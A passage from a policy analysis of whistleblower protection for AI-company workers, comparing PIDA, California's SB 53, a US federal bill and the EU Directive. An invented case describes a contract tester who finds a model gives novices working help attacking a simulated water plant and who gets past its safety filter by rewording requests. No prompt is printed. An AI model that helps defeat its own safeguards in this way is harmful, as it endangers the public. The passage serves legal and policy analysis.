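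But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The US bill adds members of Congress, regulators and law enforcement agencies as recipients of reports. AISI is not a regulator, so a British clause that copied this list would leave out the body best able to understand the reports.

The guides disagree about how many recipients workers should be able to report to. The Institute wants a designated office or hotline, and suggests that the law could protect only reports made there if companies worry about their secrets getting out. Ganz and Koch want a choice of internal and official recipients, with ready access to technical experts. A single office would be easier for workers to find, but they would have nowhere else to report if it ignored them.

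None of the American texts protects a worker who goes to the press. Ganz and Koch advise against changing this, because American law has no precedent for such protection. But in the same month both put their names to Gitau and colleagues' paper, which recommends protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The EU Directive has similar conditions. The argument from precedent does not apply in Britain, where PIDA has protected some disclosures to journalists since 1999. A British clause that protected only disclosures to official recipients would take away an existing right.

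### Confidentiality agreements

SB 53, the US bill, the EU Directive and PIDA all stop an employer from using a contract to block a protected disclosure. The US bill also prevents companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration first.

Proposals differ on whether to punish employers for trying to prevent reports through a contract. A worker who reads a confidentiality clause may not know that part of it is void, and PIDA does not penalise the employer for including that part. The Institute thinks it would be less controversial to make such terms unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues would make any use of a contract to discourage reporting unlawful, as the SEC already does for reports about securities. SB 53 also bans such contracts, and requires companies to remind covered employees of their rights, for example with a written notice each year. British employers could put that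 notice in the confidentiality clause at almost no cost.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The Institute takes companies' secrets more seriously than Ganz and Koch do. It warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one of the rival's engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help somebody reproduce it.

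American law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report a suspected breach of law. It doesn't cover a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. The US bill leaves this gap open, and may make it worse by protecting only a "lawful act" of providing information, because a company could argue that revealing its secrets was not lawful. Ganz and Koch would give immunity for every protected disclosure, and their guide has no exception for trade secrets.

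SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by limiting who can receive a report, and it lets the state keep reports confidential. The EU allows whistleblowers to reveal a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to expose the breach.

A British clause could vary what a worker may reveal depending on who receives it. AISI would need the prompts and the model's full answers to check a result. A journalist would need to know that the model gives working help with a nerve agent, but not what the help was. Hardly anyone needs the model's weights to show that it is dangerous, so the clause could protect sharing them only in a report to AISI about their theft.

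### Remedies and proof

Both American texts use a test that is much more favourable to workers than the British test for dismissal. The worker must show that the report was a contributing factor in the bad treatment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. Ellen, whose dismissal was 70% about lateness and 30% about her email, would probably win under this test, because her managing director admitted that he might have overlooked someone else's lateness.

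Gitau and colleagues would also presume retaliation whenever a company acts within 90 days of a report. The EU Directive has no such time limit. Under the Directive, once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the employer has to justify its action. The EU rule would be easier to adopt because British civil courts do not use a "clear and convincing" standard. The 2022 bill for an Office already contained a rule close to the EU's.

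The US bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and damages that include legal costs. It does not mention shares, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of about $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in shares. Double back pay for a year would be about $557,000 if it counted only salary, and $1.1 million if it also counted shares. A British tribunal can already include lost shares, because compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal has no cap, but a private company's shares are hard to value.

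Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues want to let foreign whistleblowers in America stay and work while a complaint is pending. In Britain, a sponsored worker who loses a job normally has about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, while a tribunal may take years. Ministers could change the immigration rules to give sponsored whistleblowers in every industry more time.

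The injunctions in California's SB 53 are the most useful feature for Parliament to copy. A court must grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. British interim relief is available only after a dismissal, and the worker must show a "pretty good chance" of winning. But California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

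### An invented case: a release that broke no law

Owen tests models at the London office of an American developer. An agency supplies him on a six-month contract. In October 2026 he finds that people with no hacking experience can use a new model to take over a simulated water treatment plant in 6 of 40 attempts. The company adds a filter, and Owen gets round it in an afternoon by rewording the request. The executive responsible for releases approves the model anyway, which the company's safety framework allows. Owen emails her his results and warns that somebody could poison a town's water. Nine days later the company ends his contract.

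The table shows how he would fare under PIDA, under British clauses copied from SB 53 and the US bill, and under the UK Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill* of 2022. Each row assumes he got past the rows above it.

| | PIDA today | Clause copied from SB 53 | Clause copied from the US bill | Office under the 2022 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Owen covered? | Probably, as an agency worker | No | Yes | Yes |
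| Is the danger covered? | Probably, if he believed people were likely to be endangered | No, because a person directs the attack | Only if the filter was not an appropriate response | Yes; it is enough that the danger "may occur" |
| Can he take it to AISI? | Only on the stricter conditions | Yes, as a government body | No, because AISI is not a regulator | Yes, if that is reasonable |
| Must anyone look into it? | No | Yes, the company, if it is large enough | No | Yes, the Office must at least assess it |
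| Can he get quick relief? | No, because he is not an employee | Yes, a court injunction | No injunction; he must complain to officials first | Yes, an order from the Office |

PIDA protects Owen better than its reputation suggests. He gave specific information to the person responsible, and he can try the health and safety argument, which requires no minimum number of deaths. Because he is not an employee, the end of his contract counts as a detriment, so the easier test of causation applies. But if he had negotiated his own terms and worked for several clients, he would probably fail at the first step, which is showing that he is a worker.

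The clause copied from California would exclude Owen on two grounds before anyone considered why he lost the work. The American federal wording would cover him, but the company would call the filter an appropriate response, and Owen would have to show how easily he had got round it.

A clause that combined the better choices would cover anyone with access to the model under an agreement, drop the word "likely" and name AISI as a recipient. Owen could then send AISI his prompts the same evening. AISI could repeat his test and call the company, but it could not delay the release. Ganz and Koch say an agency with power to act matters as much as the protection, and a whistleblowing clause cannot give an agency that power.

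The Office would help Owen most after he lost the contract, since it could order the company to restore his pay while it investigated. It would do less about the model, because it would normally refer his report to the relevant regulator, and there isn't one. The Office could itself investigate a serious risk to the public, but it would have to ask AISI what the results meant. It might also struggle to obtain the records of the release decision if they were in California.

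### A clause in an AI law or a change to the general law

Ganz and Koch wrote their recommendations to fit either an AI bill or an existing whistleblowing law. In Britain, ministers could make two of the changes by order, without a new Act. They could add AISI to the list of prescribed persons, and they could use a power in the 1996 Act to extend the meaning of "worker" to include outside testers. Both orders could be in place within months.

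Changing the list of wrongdoing, the test of cause or the rules on interim relief requires an Act of Parliament. This could be an AI Act or a reform of the general whistleblowing law. It is hard to say which would be faster, since there is no frontier AI bill and ministers are still consulting on the general law. A dispute with developers unrelated to whistleblowing could stall an AI bill, while general reform could be delayed because every employer in the country has an interest in it.

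An AI clause also has to define either an AI company or AI itself, which a change to the general law would not. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, according to the Institute's analysis, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have done so. An engineer at another leading laboratory might not know whether the law covered her until after she had spoken up. The US bill avoids this problem by applying to employers in any industry and defining AI instead. Its definition is broad but leaves out common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

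The American examples are weaker precedents for a separate clause than they look. Luskin lists federal whistleblower laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Congress legislated for one industry at a time because the United States has no general federal protection for private-sector workers, whereas Britain has had general protection for more than 25 years.

Suppose an AI clause adopted the American test of cause. A hospital buys a model that spots sepsis. An engineer at the developer reports that it misses cases, and so does a nurse on the ward. Each is dismissed, 70% for lateness and 30% for the report. The engineer would probably win under the AI clause, while the nurse would lose under the general law. Parliament would find it hard to justify giving the better-paid engineer more protection when both women gave the same warning about the same model.

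The Institute fairly argues that a separate law would help because people are more likely to come forward if they have heard of a law meant for them. A required notice in every AI company's contracts could achieve much of that. The choice of AISI as a recipient and the rules on prompts and model weights belong in an AI law because they would be irrelevant to a hospital or a food factory. The wider definition of danger, the test of cause and the injunctions would help Ellen as much as Owen, so they belong in the 1996 Act. If reform of that Act stalled, Parliament could put these changes in an AI law with an expiry date, so that ministers had to revisit protection for everyone else.
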